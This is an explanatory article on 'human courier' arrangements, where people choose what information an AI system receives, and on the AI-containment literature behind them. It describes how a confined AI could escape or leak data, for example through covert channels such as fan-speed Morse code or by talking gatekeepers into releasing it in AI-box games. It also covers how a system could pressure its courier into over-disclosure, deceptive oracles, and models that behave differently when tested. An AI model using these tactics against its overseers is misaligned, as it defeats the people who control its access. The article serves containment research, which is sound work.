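# Human Couriers of Information to Capable AI Systems

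## What a human courier arrangement is

In a human courier arrangement, an AI system cannot look anything up. It has no connection to a database, file server, code repository, mailbox or any other data store. People, called couriers, choose what information the system receives and pass it over by hand. The system works from that information and what it learned in training.

The purpose of a courier arrangement is containment, which limits what an AI system can learn from the outside world or do to it, whatever the system's aims. Researchers have debated how to confine powerful AI for years, often focusing on an oracle, a confined system that may only answer questions. A practical model is the air-gapped computer, which has no network connection to other machines, so staff carry files to it by hand. Many AI products in 2026 instead give the system direct access to a data store, which it queries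 itself.

### Context, tools and agents

These systems are built around a large language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text how to continue a text sensibly. Its output depends on its training and on its context, the text it has to work from at that moment. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines context as the set of tokens (words or pieces of words) that go into the model when it generates output. This includes instructions, the conversation so far, pasted documents and the results of earlier steps. A file that is in neither the context nor the training data has no effect on the answer, even if it is stored on the same company's disks.

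An agent is a model that can act as well as write. Anthropic describes agents as "LLMs [large language models] autonomously using tools in a loop". A tool is an action that an ordinary program around the model can carry out for it, such as searching a folder, querying a database or sending an email. The model writes a tool's name and inputs, and the program runs the tool and adds the result to the model's context. The model then reads the longer context and writes its next step, which may be to use another tool. This repeats until the model has an answer.

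The surrounding program therefore controls what the model can access. Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, part of the manual for its coding agent Claude Code, explains that the program applies permission rules, while instructions to the model only shape what the model attempts. If the program has no tool for opening the mailbox, nothing the model writes will open it, barring a flaw in the program.

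Direct access also lets an agent see what information is available. Many agents hold only references, such as file paths, stored queries and web links, and load the contents when needed. Folder names, file sizes and dates help them decide where to look next. Claude Code can analyse a large database this way without loading all of it, by running narrow queries and viewing only the first or last lines of a result. Anthropic released an open standard, the Model Context Protocol, to make connections between models and data easier to build. The announcement, *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, treats models' "isolation from data" as the problem to solve, whereas a courier arrangement keeps that isolation on purpose.

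### A thousand invoices

Suppose a company finds that it has paid some of its 1,000 supplier invoices twice, and asks an AI system why. With direct access to the company's records, the system would probably start by searching for payments to the same supplier for the same amount, which would give it a full list of the double payments. It could then check what they have in common, such as the date, the clerk or the version of the payment program, and follow the best lead into the program's change history or the finance department's email. If the system relied on a human courier to bring it this information, it might receive far less.

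| Data store | Open to the system with direct access | Handed over by a courier |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts database | All 1,000 invoices and every payment against them | The table layout (names of columns, no entries) and five invoices that the company paid twice |
| Supplier list | Names, addresses, bank details | Nothing |
| Code repository | All the company's programs, with their history | The current code of the payment program |
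| Finance mailbox | Letters to and from suppliers and staff | Nothing |

The right-hand column follows the rule that the system can receive information but not fetch it. The system may still have tools that work on what it has received, such as a calculator or a closed workspace for running code. If that workspace gets an internet connection, the system can fetch information, and this is no longer a human courier arrangement.

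A courier can follow the rule and still hand over a lot of information. Someone who uploads the entire accounts database, for example, is a courier but has given away most of what the arrangement could have protected.

### One handover, step by step

A handover is one transfer of chosen information from a person to the AI system. It has six steps: request, selection, preparation, crossing, use and answer.

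The request is a message in which the system asks its courier for information. In the invoice case, it might ask for the layout of the tables that record invoices and payments, a few examples of double payment, and the program that sends the money. The system has no folder listing or search box, so it has to rely on what the courier has already told it and on general knowledge of how companies keep accounts. As a result, it may ask for a table that does not exist or fail to ask for the one that matters.

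The courier has to find the material and decide how much of it to release, which takes access rights and some understanding of accounts. One possible mistake is over-disclosure, which is handing over more than the task needs or the rules allow, such as all 1,000 invoices when five would do. The other is omission, which is leaving out information that the task needs. For example, if all five invoices date from a week in March when the payment program resent a batch after a lost connection, the system has no sign that in other months clerks entered the same invoice under two different numbers.

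The courier then prepares the material by cutting, redacting and changing its format. They might blank out bank account numbers, delete a password that a programmer left in the code, and export the invoices as plain text, since a spreadsheet can contain hidden columns. Preparation can also destroy evidence. If the courier replaces each supplier's name with a code, a supplier listed as both "Ltd" and "Limited" gets two unrelated codes. The AI then can't see that the two names belong to one supplier, which could explain a double payment.

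The crossing is the moment when the material reaches the system. In an office, someone may paste it into a chat window. If the system runs on a machine with no network connection, someone carries the material over on a drive. Either method fits the definition, provided that the company's data has no other route into the system's context.

During use, the system reads the code, compares it with the five invoices and looks for a fault that would produce them. The courier can no longer control what the system infers from the material, which can include things nobody meant to reveal, such as the company's approximate size or what it buys.

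The system's answer goes back to a person. It may be an explanation (the program resends a batch when the bank's confirmation arrives late), a repaired version of the program, or a further request, which starts another handover. A courier arrangement restricts what information reaches the system, but the system can still affect things outside through its answers. If an employee installs the repaired program without reading it, for example, the system can influence the company's payments without anyone having checked its work.

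Much of this will be familiar to anyone who has pasted a document into a chatbot. Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* describes that routine as "slow, manual" and liable to leave out important context, and using a courier has much the same drawbacks. The difference is that people usually paste because no connection is available, whereas a courier is used because someone decided not to connect the system.

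A courier who selects information well can also help the system in ways unrelated to safety, because models recall a context less accurately as it grows longer, an effect called context rot. In a guide for developers, Anthropic advises aiming for the smallest set of useful tokens, but it also expects models to do more of the selection themselves as they improve, with "progressively less human curation." An agent with direct access can correct a poor selection by searching again, while a system with a courier has to notice the gap, ask for what is missing, and wait.

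### Approval prompts, read-only access and sealed products

Several common safeguards resemble a courier arrangement but protect different things. The one most easily confused with it is the approval prompt, a request that a person allow or refuse one action the AI system is about to take. Both use a person as an intermediary, but with an approval prompt, the system has composed the action itself and already has the access needed to take it.

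Permission prompts also tend to be more common for changes than for reading. By default, Claude Code reads and searches the files in its working folder without asking, but asks before it edits a file or runs most commands. The prompt shows the command, and the replies Anthropic lists include one that stops further prompts for that command and one that hands the review to an automatic classifier. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes several settings for connected apps. Under the strictest, ChatGPT asks before it reads anything. A looser setting lets it read freely and ask only before making changes, and the loosest, where available, removes the extra prompts. The app stays connected under all of these settings. According to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*, switching between them "only changes when ChatGPT asks before using the access the app already has".

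The strict setting comes closest to a courier, but employees can still approve a search without seeing what it will return. In the invoice case, an employee might get a prompt to approve a search of the finance mailbox for the word "duplicate". If the employee clicks yes, everything the search finds goes into the context, including messages the employee has never read, whereas a courier would have the messages in hand before deciding whether to pass them on.

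Read-only access lets a system look at a data store without changing it. Claude Code, for example, has a planning mode in which the agent explores files without editing the source code. For the company with the invoices, read-only access would prevent the system from deleting a record or making a third payment. It would not keep supplier bank details out of the system's context, and a system can pass on information from its context. OpenAI notes, for example, that ChatGPT may draw on material from connected apps when it writes web search queries.

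A company might try to close that gap by leaving the system connected and forbidding it to read particular files, but such a rule is hard to enforce. Anthropic warns that in Claude Code, a rule against reading a file covers the built-in file tools and common commands, but not a script that opens the file itself. Blocking the script requires enforcement by the operating system. A company doesn't need such a rule for a file that nobody has given the system and that the system has no way to reach.

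The word "air-gapped" causes a different confusion, because a model cut off from outside networks can still have direct access to data as broad as anywhere else. Google Distributed Cloud, a version of Google's cloud for customers' own premises, has one form that is fully disconnected from outside networks. Sambi (2026), a Google vice president, presents it as a way to bring the company's Gemini models "to wherever your data is". The model and the data are isolated together. According to Techzine's *Google brings Gemini to on-premises data centers with Distributed Cloud*, the product line was to include a search agent with connectors for common business systems and access to all company data, within the rights of the user who asks.

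Such a product is meant to keep data from outsiders like a cloud provider, a foreign government or a hacker. A courier arrangement is meant to guard against the AI system itself, so it places the boundary between the model and the data. An organisation worried about both can run the model on an isolated machine and still have people decide what goes into it. If the company bought only the sealed product, its AI system could still read every invoice.

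### The move towards connected agents

The market is moving away from couriers. OpenAI's Dots, personal agents inside ChatGPT, browse the web, send emails and make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Dots were first offered on the company's $100 plan and opened to $20-a-month subscribers in December 2026. Each Dot runs on its own cloud computer with a browser, and plugins link it to any of over 4,000 apps (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*). *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (Parvez, 2026) lists emails, logins and calendar events among the things that both Dots and Meta's rival agent, Muse, can access. Anthropic also has a personal agent in preview, *Claude Duet*, whose product page advertises more than 6,000 connectors and plugins, including Gmail, Google Drive and the bookkeeping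 program QuickBooks. Dots and Duet both stop for the user's approval at certain points, but they stay connected to the user's accounts.

Office work shows why customers accept this. ChatGPT Work, an agent that OpenAI released in July 2026, connects to Slack, SharePoint, email, customer records and other internal tools. In *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), OpenAI reports that its own finance teams cut the month-end closing of the books, along with forecasting, from days to hours. The agent helped them find the source data, move it into spreadsheets, reconcile it and check the results. This work resembles the invoice problem, and in a courier arrangement the system could not find the data itself. The figure does not show how much of the saving came from access and how much from a capable model, so it does not measure the time lost by using a courier, though it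 suggests that this loss is worth measuring.

Using a courier helps contain an AI system but takes more work. This tradeoff is easiest to see by comparing hand delivery with direct access, although there are designs in between. In the invoice case, the system never holds a supplier's bank details and cannot search the mailbox or send a payment, as long as the courier chooses well what to share and nobody carries out the system's answers without reading them. However, an employee has to spend time on every request, and the resulting explanation may fit five invoices but not the rest.

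## The case for controlling what an AI system is told

The argument for withholding information from a capable machine began with ordinary software. On the shared computers of the early 1970s, a customer who ran someone else's program had to give it data to work on. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how the customer could stop it from passing that data to the program's owner. Writers on AI later took up this problem and added the concern that a clever enough machine might use what it learns to influence the people around it.

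### Programs that leak

If a borrowed program does its job badly, the customer has the wrong results as evidence, but if it leaks the customer's data, there is usually no sign. Some of the leaks on Lampson's list are simple, such as writing the data to a file that the program's owner can open. Others are harder to spot. The owner has to receive a copy of the bill, so the program can hide a few bits of data in the amount charged. It can also alternate between heavy calculation and heavy disk use, so that a second program on the same machine can read a message in the changes of speed. Lampson called this last kind of leak a covert channel because nobody designed it to carry information.

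Lampson proposed that any program the borrowed program calls must be either trusted or confined too, and that the customer must determine what goes into the bill and into every covert channel. Forbidding all calls to other programs would be stricter but unworkable, because the program couldn't even open a file, which is a job for the operating system. He doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. Where blocking a covert channel would take too many resources, he suggested limiting how much data it can carry. Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that closing covert channels seemed to carry an "unreasonable performance penalty", according to lecture slides from Purdue University.

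Nearly all of this concerns data on its way out. Lampson devotes one sentence to data on its way in, where he says that a cautious customer grants access only to the items the program needs. Unlike the other precautions, this one works even if the customer has overlooked a channel, because a program cannot leak a file it never had. A human courier applies the same precaution by hand. In the invoice case, the AI system cannot hide a supplier's bank account number in its answer if it has no way to obtain the number.

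### Chalmers's leakproof world

*The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) gives a different reason to control what goes in. Chalmers, a philosopher, distinguishes three levels of machine. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++, or superintelligence, is as far above that human as the human is above a mouse. He proposes building early systems in a virtual world from which they cannot act directly on ours. People could then study them and decide whether they are benign before giving them more access. Ideally this world would be leakproof, meaning that nothing could get out.

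Chalmers then argues that the ideal is impossible, or at least pointless. A machine is of no use to people unless they can at least observe it, and whatever they observe has already leaked out. People can also connect the system to the internet or give it a body whenever they choose, so it could escape without a software fault by getting someone to let it out. If it can talk to people, it can tell them about the diseases it would cure and the lives it would save in the coming days. Even without conversation, a superintelligence that had read human texts could model our psychology and behave, while we watched, in whatever way would get it released.

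Chalmers concludes that people "must also prevent information from leaking in." They should not communicate directly with the system or give it information about themselves. They should also keep quirks out of the virtual world's design, because the system could infer something about the designers from them. Even then, he expects a superintelligence to find clues that everyone had missed, and he writes that "if it wants to escape, it almost certainly will."

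Chalmers is more optimistic about earlier systems, AI and the first AI+. He thinks it reasonable to expect a period in which people can observe them without giving them control over our world. He considers this "almost certainly safer" than building them with bodies, though not foolproof. In a later reply to commentators, he repeated that the greatest danger of leakage comes from simulations that someone observes.

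A courier arrangement is much looser than what Chalmers describes. The courier communicates directly with the system by reading and answering its requests, and often hands over material about people. His argument therefore supports couriers only in part. The part that still applies is that the less a system knows about the people who could give it more access, the less information it can use to try to influence them.

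### Requirements for a container

*Leakproofing the singularity* (Yampolskiy, 2011) combined the two lines of thought. Yampolskiy defines the AI confinement problem as keeping an AI system in an environment where it cannot exchange information with the outside, through legitimate or covert channels, unless the people in charge have authorised the exchange. This covers both directions, so confinement is breached by an unauthorised file going in as much as by a secret message coming out. His later essay, *The AI containment problem*, restates Lampson's rules for AI and gives a newer example of a covert channel, in which a system sends Morse code by controlling its processor's cooling fan. He thinks secure confinement is unlikely to last, but hopes it will give researchers more time to find a permanent solution.

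James Babcock, János Kramár and Yampolskiy treated the problem as an engineering task. Their first paper, *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), starts from the need to test artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that performs at a human level on most cognitive tasks, before anyone uses it. Testing may itself be dangerous, so the system needs a container. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) gives a fuller account, in which the container must stop the system from falsifying its tests, disabling the monitoring, hiding copies of itself in the hardware or breaking into other computers. An air gap deals with only part of this, since the system can still tamper with the machine it runs on. The container also has to be convenient enough that researchers do not break a safeguard to get their work done.

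Babcock and colleagues treat managing sensitive information as a separate part of containing an AI system. They sort containment into three levels by how much inconvenience researchers would accept, and each level limits what the system knows in a different way.

| Level | Burden on researchers | Limits on information |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Simple and convenient | Researchers avoid sharing sensitive material, perhaps with the help of a content filter |
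| Medium | Modest extra cost | The system deals only with a virtual environment or a well-defined task that holds few clues about the outside world |
| Heavy | More than most would accept | The system runs entirely inside a virtual world, with a proof that nothing significant about the outside can be deduced from it |

A courier who picks out documents is closest to the light level, where a person decides what to share. Babcock and colleagues think light measures are unlikely to be enough for a superintelligence but may help with less powerful systems. They also doubt that anyone can obtain the proof the heavy level requires.

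Their list of sensitive material includes personal information about the researchers, books on psychology, negotiation and computer security, and manuals for the software and hardware that the system runs on. They argue that hiding this material is more feasible here than in ordinary computer security, because researchers control everything the system learns from. This argument is weaker for today's large language models. Developers choose the training data, but it includes so much human writing that a model has probably learned a good deal of psychology and computer security before its first handover. A courier can still withhold local facts, such as who works in the finance department or which programs guard the payment system.

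Limiting what AI systems are told also conflicts with another safety aim. Some researchers want these systems to learn what people value, which requires information about people's preferences, but the same information helps a system manipulate them. Babcock and colleagues suggest that some selection of this information might be enough for learning values but too little for manipulation, and they leave the question for future research.

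### The objection from inference

The main objection is that a very capable system can work out much of what people withhold. Armstrong (2013), in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, draws on *Thinking inside the box*, a longer paper he wrote with Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. He thinks limiting an oracle's answers would be very useful. He ranks three further measures from most to least useful: resetting the oracle after each run, running it inside nested virtual machines so that it encounters fake levels of reality, and restricting its input.

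Armstrong puts input last because an oracle "can deduce huge amounts of information from any question we ask". He supports this with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. In Ray Solomonoff's general method of prediction, which uses program length, an ideal reasoner considers every program that could have produced the data it has seen. It gives each one a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the program's length in bits, so simpler explanations count for more. No computer can calculate these weights exactly, but Armstrong expects a superintelligence to approximate them better than people can. The person asking a question could not foresee what the superintelligence would conclude from it, and would never find out what they had revealed. Armstrong makes an exception for "certain closed situations" but does not describe them.

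If a system assigns probability P(h) to a fact h before reading a message x, and P(h | x) afterwards, the message has given it log₂[P(h | x) / P(h)] bits of information about h. This figure depends on the system's probabilities, but a courier can only estimate it using their own. Suppose the company numbers its invoices in the order they arrive, and the five handed over, all from one week in March, are numbered from 204 to 223. The courier may not notice anything, but a system could infer that the company received at least 20 invoices that week, a rate of roughly 1,000 a year.

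### What even a superintelligence cannot deduce

Despite this objection, input control can keep some facts even from a superintelligence. Suppose a supplier's account number is eight random digits, which gives 100 million possibilities, or about 27 bits. If the courier blanks it out and nothing else in the material depends on it, the message contains no evidence about the number. P(h | x) then equals P(h) for any reasoner, however intelligent, and the gain is zero. By contrast, the invoice numbering gives some evidence of how many invoices there are.

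The same goes for passwords and for much of what people write to each other in private. A courier can keep these from a system of any ability if it has no other way to learn them. Human psychology and the laws of physics leave traces almost everywhere, so a courier can hide them only from a system that fails to read those traces.

Armstrong's other point, that people cannot tell how much they give away, also needs qualifying. A message of n bits can distinguish at most 2ⁿ cases, so on average it cannot give the system more than n bits of information about the outside world. This bound resembles Lampson's suggestion of limiting a channel that nobody can close. But it offers little reassurance, because a page of 2,000 characters, stored in the usual way, takes up 16,000 bits, and 33 bits are enough to single out one person among eight billion. The calculation is useful for very short messages,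 but few real tasks can be done with messages that short.

People disagree about how much an AI system can infer from traces. Babcock and colleagues report that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, thinks a superintelligent mind could learn much of how the world works from very little data. Dileep George, co-founder of the AI company Vicarious, holds that learning takes a great deal of gradual observation. In 2017, the existing theory could not settle this. Researchers need less theory for systems they can test, because they can remove a fact from a document and check whether the model recovers it. Armstrong's claim that the loss is impossible to know is therefore strongest for systems far more capable than humans, which may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

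His ranking also compares only ways to restrict an oracle that is already in a box, whereas a company is choosing between a courier and direct access. With direct access, the system can read the mailbox instead of having to infer what is in it. The system may be able to reconstruct part of the mailbox from five invoices, but that doesn't justify giving it the rest.

Armstrong himself describes a case where restricting input helps. Someone could ask the same question of several oracles that cannot communicate with each other. A deceptive oracle would then need the others to choose the same lie, which is unlikely if their aims differ and none knows the others' aims.

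### What the incomputability result covers

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) raises a different, mathematical challenge, arguing that total containment is impossible in principle. The argument builds on the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will eventually stop on a given input. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can do this correctly in every case.

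The proof is by contradiction. Suppose there were a perfect checker that could decide, for any program and input, whether running them would harm humans. For any program T and input I, one could write a new program that first runs T on I in isolation and then, if T stops, does something harmful. The new program causes harm exactly when T stops, so running the checker on it would show whether T stops, for every possible T and I. Turing showed that this is impossible, so the perfect checker cannot exist. A guard that lets a program run only when it is harmless cannot exist either, because it would need the checker.

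The result rules out a single method that is right about every program, but people can still prove things about a particular design. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with busy beavers, tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before they stop. No general procedure can identify them, and the paper describes the five-state case as unsettled, with about 40 machines whose behaviour nobody had proved. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled that case with a computer-checked proof by working through the individual machines.

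Engineers likewise verify restricted kinds of software, such as programs that schedule trains. Alfonseca and colleagues reply that this will not help with superintelligence, which would use a general-purpose programming language, have powerful sensors and take the state of the world as its input. They think progress on problems such as epidemics and poverty would require all three. But a courier arrangement gives up the last one, since the system receives a few documents instead of the state of the world. Narrower input does not prove that a system is safe, and nobody has a precise definition of harm that would cover, for example, a repaired payment program. Still, the theorem is about predicting what a program will do, and a courier can withhold a file without predicting anything. If no method can certify every system, there is more reason to limit what an uncertified one receives.

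In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), Melo, Máximo and colleagues accept that no procedure can check an arbitrary AI model for alignment. They propose building models from operations that people have already proved to be aligned, in a design that always halts. This avoids that impossibility result by giving up arbitrary programs, but someone has to supply the proofs, and today's large models lack them.

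Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, addresses the reply that real computers are finite while Turing's are not. He proves that, even on finite hardware, no method of checking highly expressive AGI systems can be infallible, complete (able to recognise every safe system) and tractable (fast enough to use) all at once. A cautious checker that rejects many safe systems is not complete, so the theorem does not rule it out. The proof for finite hardware also covers all possible hardware configurations together, whereas a company has to judge only the one it owns.

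### Is there a safe level?

Some writers consider confinement hopeless. Babcock and colleagues quote the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who says intelligence is "inherently impossible to control", and the novelist Vernor Vinge, who called confinement "intrinsically impractical". *AI Boxing (Containment)*, a reference page on the AI-risk forum LessWrong, says it is unlikely that anyone could box an AGI in the long term. In a later paper, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy accepts that partial control may be possible in some situations but expects it to be insufficient in most. These judgements mostly concern very powerful systems or long periods, so they leave open how well confinement works on weaker systems for a limited time.

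Others are more optimistic. *I've updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy*, another post from LessWrong, claims that a better software sandbox could stop a system from learning anything through side channels, which are unintended routes such as timing. If people also selected the data carefully, the post argues, the system would learn only what they gave it. It predicts, for instance, that an AI has zero chance of learning virology from a dataset that contains none. A perfect sandbox would deal with Lampson's covert channels, but the system could still draw conclusions from its legitimate input. A system that knew chemistry and the rest of biology might work out some virology, so a better example would be an account number, which is hard to infer from other facts.

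Pessimists sometimes compare confining an AI to playing chess against a far stronger opponent. *Why isn't AI containment the primary AI safety strategy* (2025) replies that people control the rules, as if they started with a king and three rooks against a lone king. This is a fair point about walls, cables and files, which people do control, but it is weaker for a courier arrangement because the AI can talk to the courier. In the AI-box experiments, people playing the AI have talked their way out.

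In *Catching Treacherous Turn*, Turchin (2021) offers the most specific middle position. He suggests that an AI system can be capable enough to be useful but not enough to break its confinement, much as operators of a nuclear power plant hold a chain reaction at a steady level that produces energy without an explosion. His example is a system about as capable as ten people working together, while anything above the level of 1,000 people would be unsafe. He calls the figure of ten an intuitive bet, based on how many people a boss typically manages in a small organisation. A single number may also be the wrong measure, since the ability to persuade people and the ability to break into computers need not grow together.

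Turchin lists about 30 safeguards and supposes that each has a 90% chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. In a courier arrangement, however, several safeguards may depend on the same person, so they could fail together. If the system misleads the courier, that person might hand over the wrong file, pass on the system's answer without checking it and tell colleagues that nothing is wrong.

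Turchin also calculates that if each question to an oracle carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of disaster, there is about a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 questions safely, but only about a 37% chance of getting through 10,000. A company that consults its system all day would reach 10,000 questions quickly, so a risk that is acceptable for a few important questions may be too high for routine work. He expects any containment system to fail eventually if millions of AI systems run for many years.

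Interest in restraining superintelligence has nevertheless revived. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses a report in which the research organisation RAND hypothesises that reliable safeguards against a superintelligent agent are feasible. The post describes these safeguards as making the outside world harder to take over, however intelligent the system is. Such safeguards would still matter after a courier had made a mistake, because they do not depend on keeping the system ignorant.

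For systems below that level, Turchin's head count is a less useful guide than his suggestion that danger comes from a combination of three things: specific skills such as programming, general knowledge of the world (including internet access), and the ability to solve problems. Writers on AI safety have usually assumed that unlimited problem-solving could make up for a lack of the other two, but Turchin thinks a moderate amount of all three might be enough to make a system dangerous. A courier can't change the skills and general knowledge a model gained in training, but does decide how much the model learns about the organisation it works for.

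## What the system asks for and how it can sway the courier

The courier decides what information about the organisation to give an AI system. The system can influence that decision because the courier first reads its requests, which are outputs like any other.

Suppose the system working on the company's double payments asks for the finance mailbox, saying that the payment program alone cannot explain the pattern. The system is telling the courier what matters, and a courier who can't read code has little basis for disagreeing. It also presents the mailbox as the only way to get an explanation, although the bank's log of confirmations might work just as well. If the courier refuses, the system can ask again the next day and give a different reason, and even a small chance of wrongly agreeing each time adds up over many requests.

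A system may press for more information than the rules allow even if it has no hidden or hostile aim, because developers train models to complete tasks and extra information usually helps.

### Three rules for asking

The strictest rule is that the system may not ask for anything, so the courier chooses the material once. In the invoice case, the system gets five invoices from one week in March and cannot ask for some from August, so it may blame the payment program for every double payment. The rule also has to cover the system's answers, because reporting that the cause will stay unclear without the finance mailbox is in effect a request for the mailbox. But a company that forbids such remarks will not learn what the system is unsure about.

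A looser rule lets the system request an item from a fixed list, such as the table layout, five more invoices from a month of its choice, or the payment program's change history. This would let it find the clerks' double entries in August. A choice from 16 items carries at most four bits of information, too little to convey an argument. However, the system cannot request anything the list's author did not foresee, such as the rota showing which temporary staff covered for the clerks. This is a serious limitation when nobody yet knows the cause of the problem.

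*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* similarly limits an oracle's answers to "yes", "no" or "undetermined". Armstrong expects this to slow social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving access or information. He warns that each further answer is another opportunity to pass on a secret message, and the same is true of repeated choices from a list.

If the system may ask freely, it can point out that two coded suppliers seem to be the same firm and request their real names. This rule is the most useful one for the company, but it also lets the system write anything to someone who can open the files. The danger depends on how well the system can persuade a person who has been told to be careful.

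### The AI-box experiments

In an AI-box experiment, one person plays a confined AI and another plays the gatekeeper, who can release it. They type to each other in private for at least two hours. Yudkowsky set up the game for people who were sure they could always refuse to release an AI, and he played the AI himself in March and July 2002. If he failed to get out, he owed the gatekeeper $10 in the first game and $20 in the second. Armstrong reports in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* that Yudkowsky persuaded the gatekeeper to release him in three of five attempts.

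The rules forbid real bribes and threats, and the gatekeeper must release the AI knowingly and voluntarily. The gatekeeper also has to keep talking and may not consult anyone else. Neither player may reveal anything but the result unless both agree. Yudkowsky wants this secrecy because people who don't know what worked on the gatekeeper can't persuade themselves that it would have failed on them. But it also prevents anyone else from checking why the gatekeepers gave in, or whether a real courier would have done the same. In the first two games, the gatekeepers stood to lose only $10 and $20, and in every game they knew that no real AI would go free.

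Five games are also too few to estimate a rate. Three releases in five would fit any true rate between about 15% and 95%, even with randomly chosen gatekeepers. Yudkowsky's policy was instead to play only against people who advocated boxing and could not imagine being persuaded. Such people may be unusually stubborn, or unusually interested in arguments about superintelligence, and an accounts clerk may be neither. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". They do suggest that how certain people are that they could refuse is a poor predictor of whether they will.

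Other people have since played the game. Tuxedage reports further wins as the AI in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, and *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a defeat from the gatekeeper's side. The most relevant game for couriers may be one that the AI lost. In *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating*, the gatekeeper held out for two hours and 20 minutes but gave the AI the medical databases of 500 US hospitals and round-the-clock video from people's phones. Under Yudkowsky's rules this is a success for the gatekeeper, because even read-only internet access is not a release. A courier who did the same would have failed badly, so the record of releases is little help in judging over-disclosure.

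### Chatbots that draw people out

*Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled trial that randomly assigned 502 people to 12 chatbots, with 40 to 45 people for each. The chatbots combined three language models with four sets of instructions. The benign version had ordinary instructions. The other three had instructions to collect personal information. One asked outright, another helped first and then asked, and the third, called reciprocal, also offered empathy and relatable stories.

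All three malicious versions collected significantly more personal information than the benign one. The two blunter versions collected the most, but people trusted them less and more often gave them false details. The reciprocal version collected less than those two, but people trusted it about as much as the benign one and were no more likely to report lying to it. The largest of the three models collected more than the smaller two. Over 90% of people who talked to a malicious chatbot disclosed something, compared with 24% of people given a form asking for personal data.

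Much of this effect may come simply from asking for personal data. In about 85% of its conversations, the benign chatbot rarely did so, while the three malicious versions all asked at similar rates. The trial therefore gives some support to a rule against requests. It also suggests that suspicion is an unreliable safeguard, because participants were hardly suspicious of the friendliest version. However, they gave away their own details, mostly things like age, hobbies and country, and no employer had told them not to.

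### How persuasive current models are

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared how well Claude 3.5 Sonnet and paid humans could steer people towards particular answers in a quiz with 1,242 participants. Quiz takers chose the suggested answer 67.5% of the time with Claude and 59.9% of the time with a human persuader. When the suggested answer was wrong, they chose it 45.7% of the time with Claude and 35.4% with a human.

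Newer models are also more persuasive than human experts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18,978 conversations, most of them about political issues. On a scale from 0 to 100, the AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. In a separate test, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. A conversation with the AI raised donations by 21 pence on average, compared with about 7 pence for canvassers.

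Conversations with more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. Even a temporary effect can harm an organisation, because a courier who has second thoughts cannot take back a file that the system has already used.

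*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026) found that models allowed to lie could raise belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it, and that people reported more trust in AI after it promoted a theory than after it argued against one. Telling the model to give only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote these theories. But a courier arrangement is supposed to work even if the system ignores such instructions.

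Screening requests for manipulative language may not help much, because a request without it could still be persuasive. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In conversations about public policy, 30.3% of the model's replies contained manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, when its instructions called for them, compared with 8.8% when it had only a hidden goal. But using cues more often did not consistently make the model more successful, and the results varied by subject and country.

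The smallest effect comes from an experiment in which the AI could argue only when the subject fitted the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use, which covertly argued against some users' views on universal basic income. After eight weeks, those users' views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely views differ from person to person). One openly persuasive conversation moved other participants' views by 0.36, about ten times as much. The covert chatbot had few opportunities to argue, and 40% of its users never saw it mention basic income. A system with a courier is closer to the open conversation, because it can raise its subject in every request.

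In all of these experiments, researchers told the AI to persuade or gave it a position to argue for. The results show what models can do, not how often a model would try to influence a courier without such instructions.

### From changed opinions to broken rules

A five-point shift on an opinion scale does not mean there is a 5% chance that a courier will hand over a forbidden file. People can change their opinions privately and without penalty, but an employee who breaks a handling rule may lose their job.

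Experiments on behaviour are somewhat closer to the courier's situation than experiments on opinion. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies, with 14,779 participants in total, in which conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, so opinion experiments may be a poor guide to what people will do. The effect was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, and signing takes very little effort.

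The finding about supporters matters for couriers because they usually want the system to succeed. Many of their decisions also require judgement, such as whether to share five invoices or 50, or whether to leave in the suppliers' names. A courier who would never break a clear rule might be easy to persuade on such questions.

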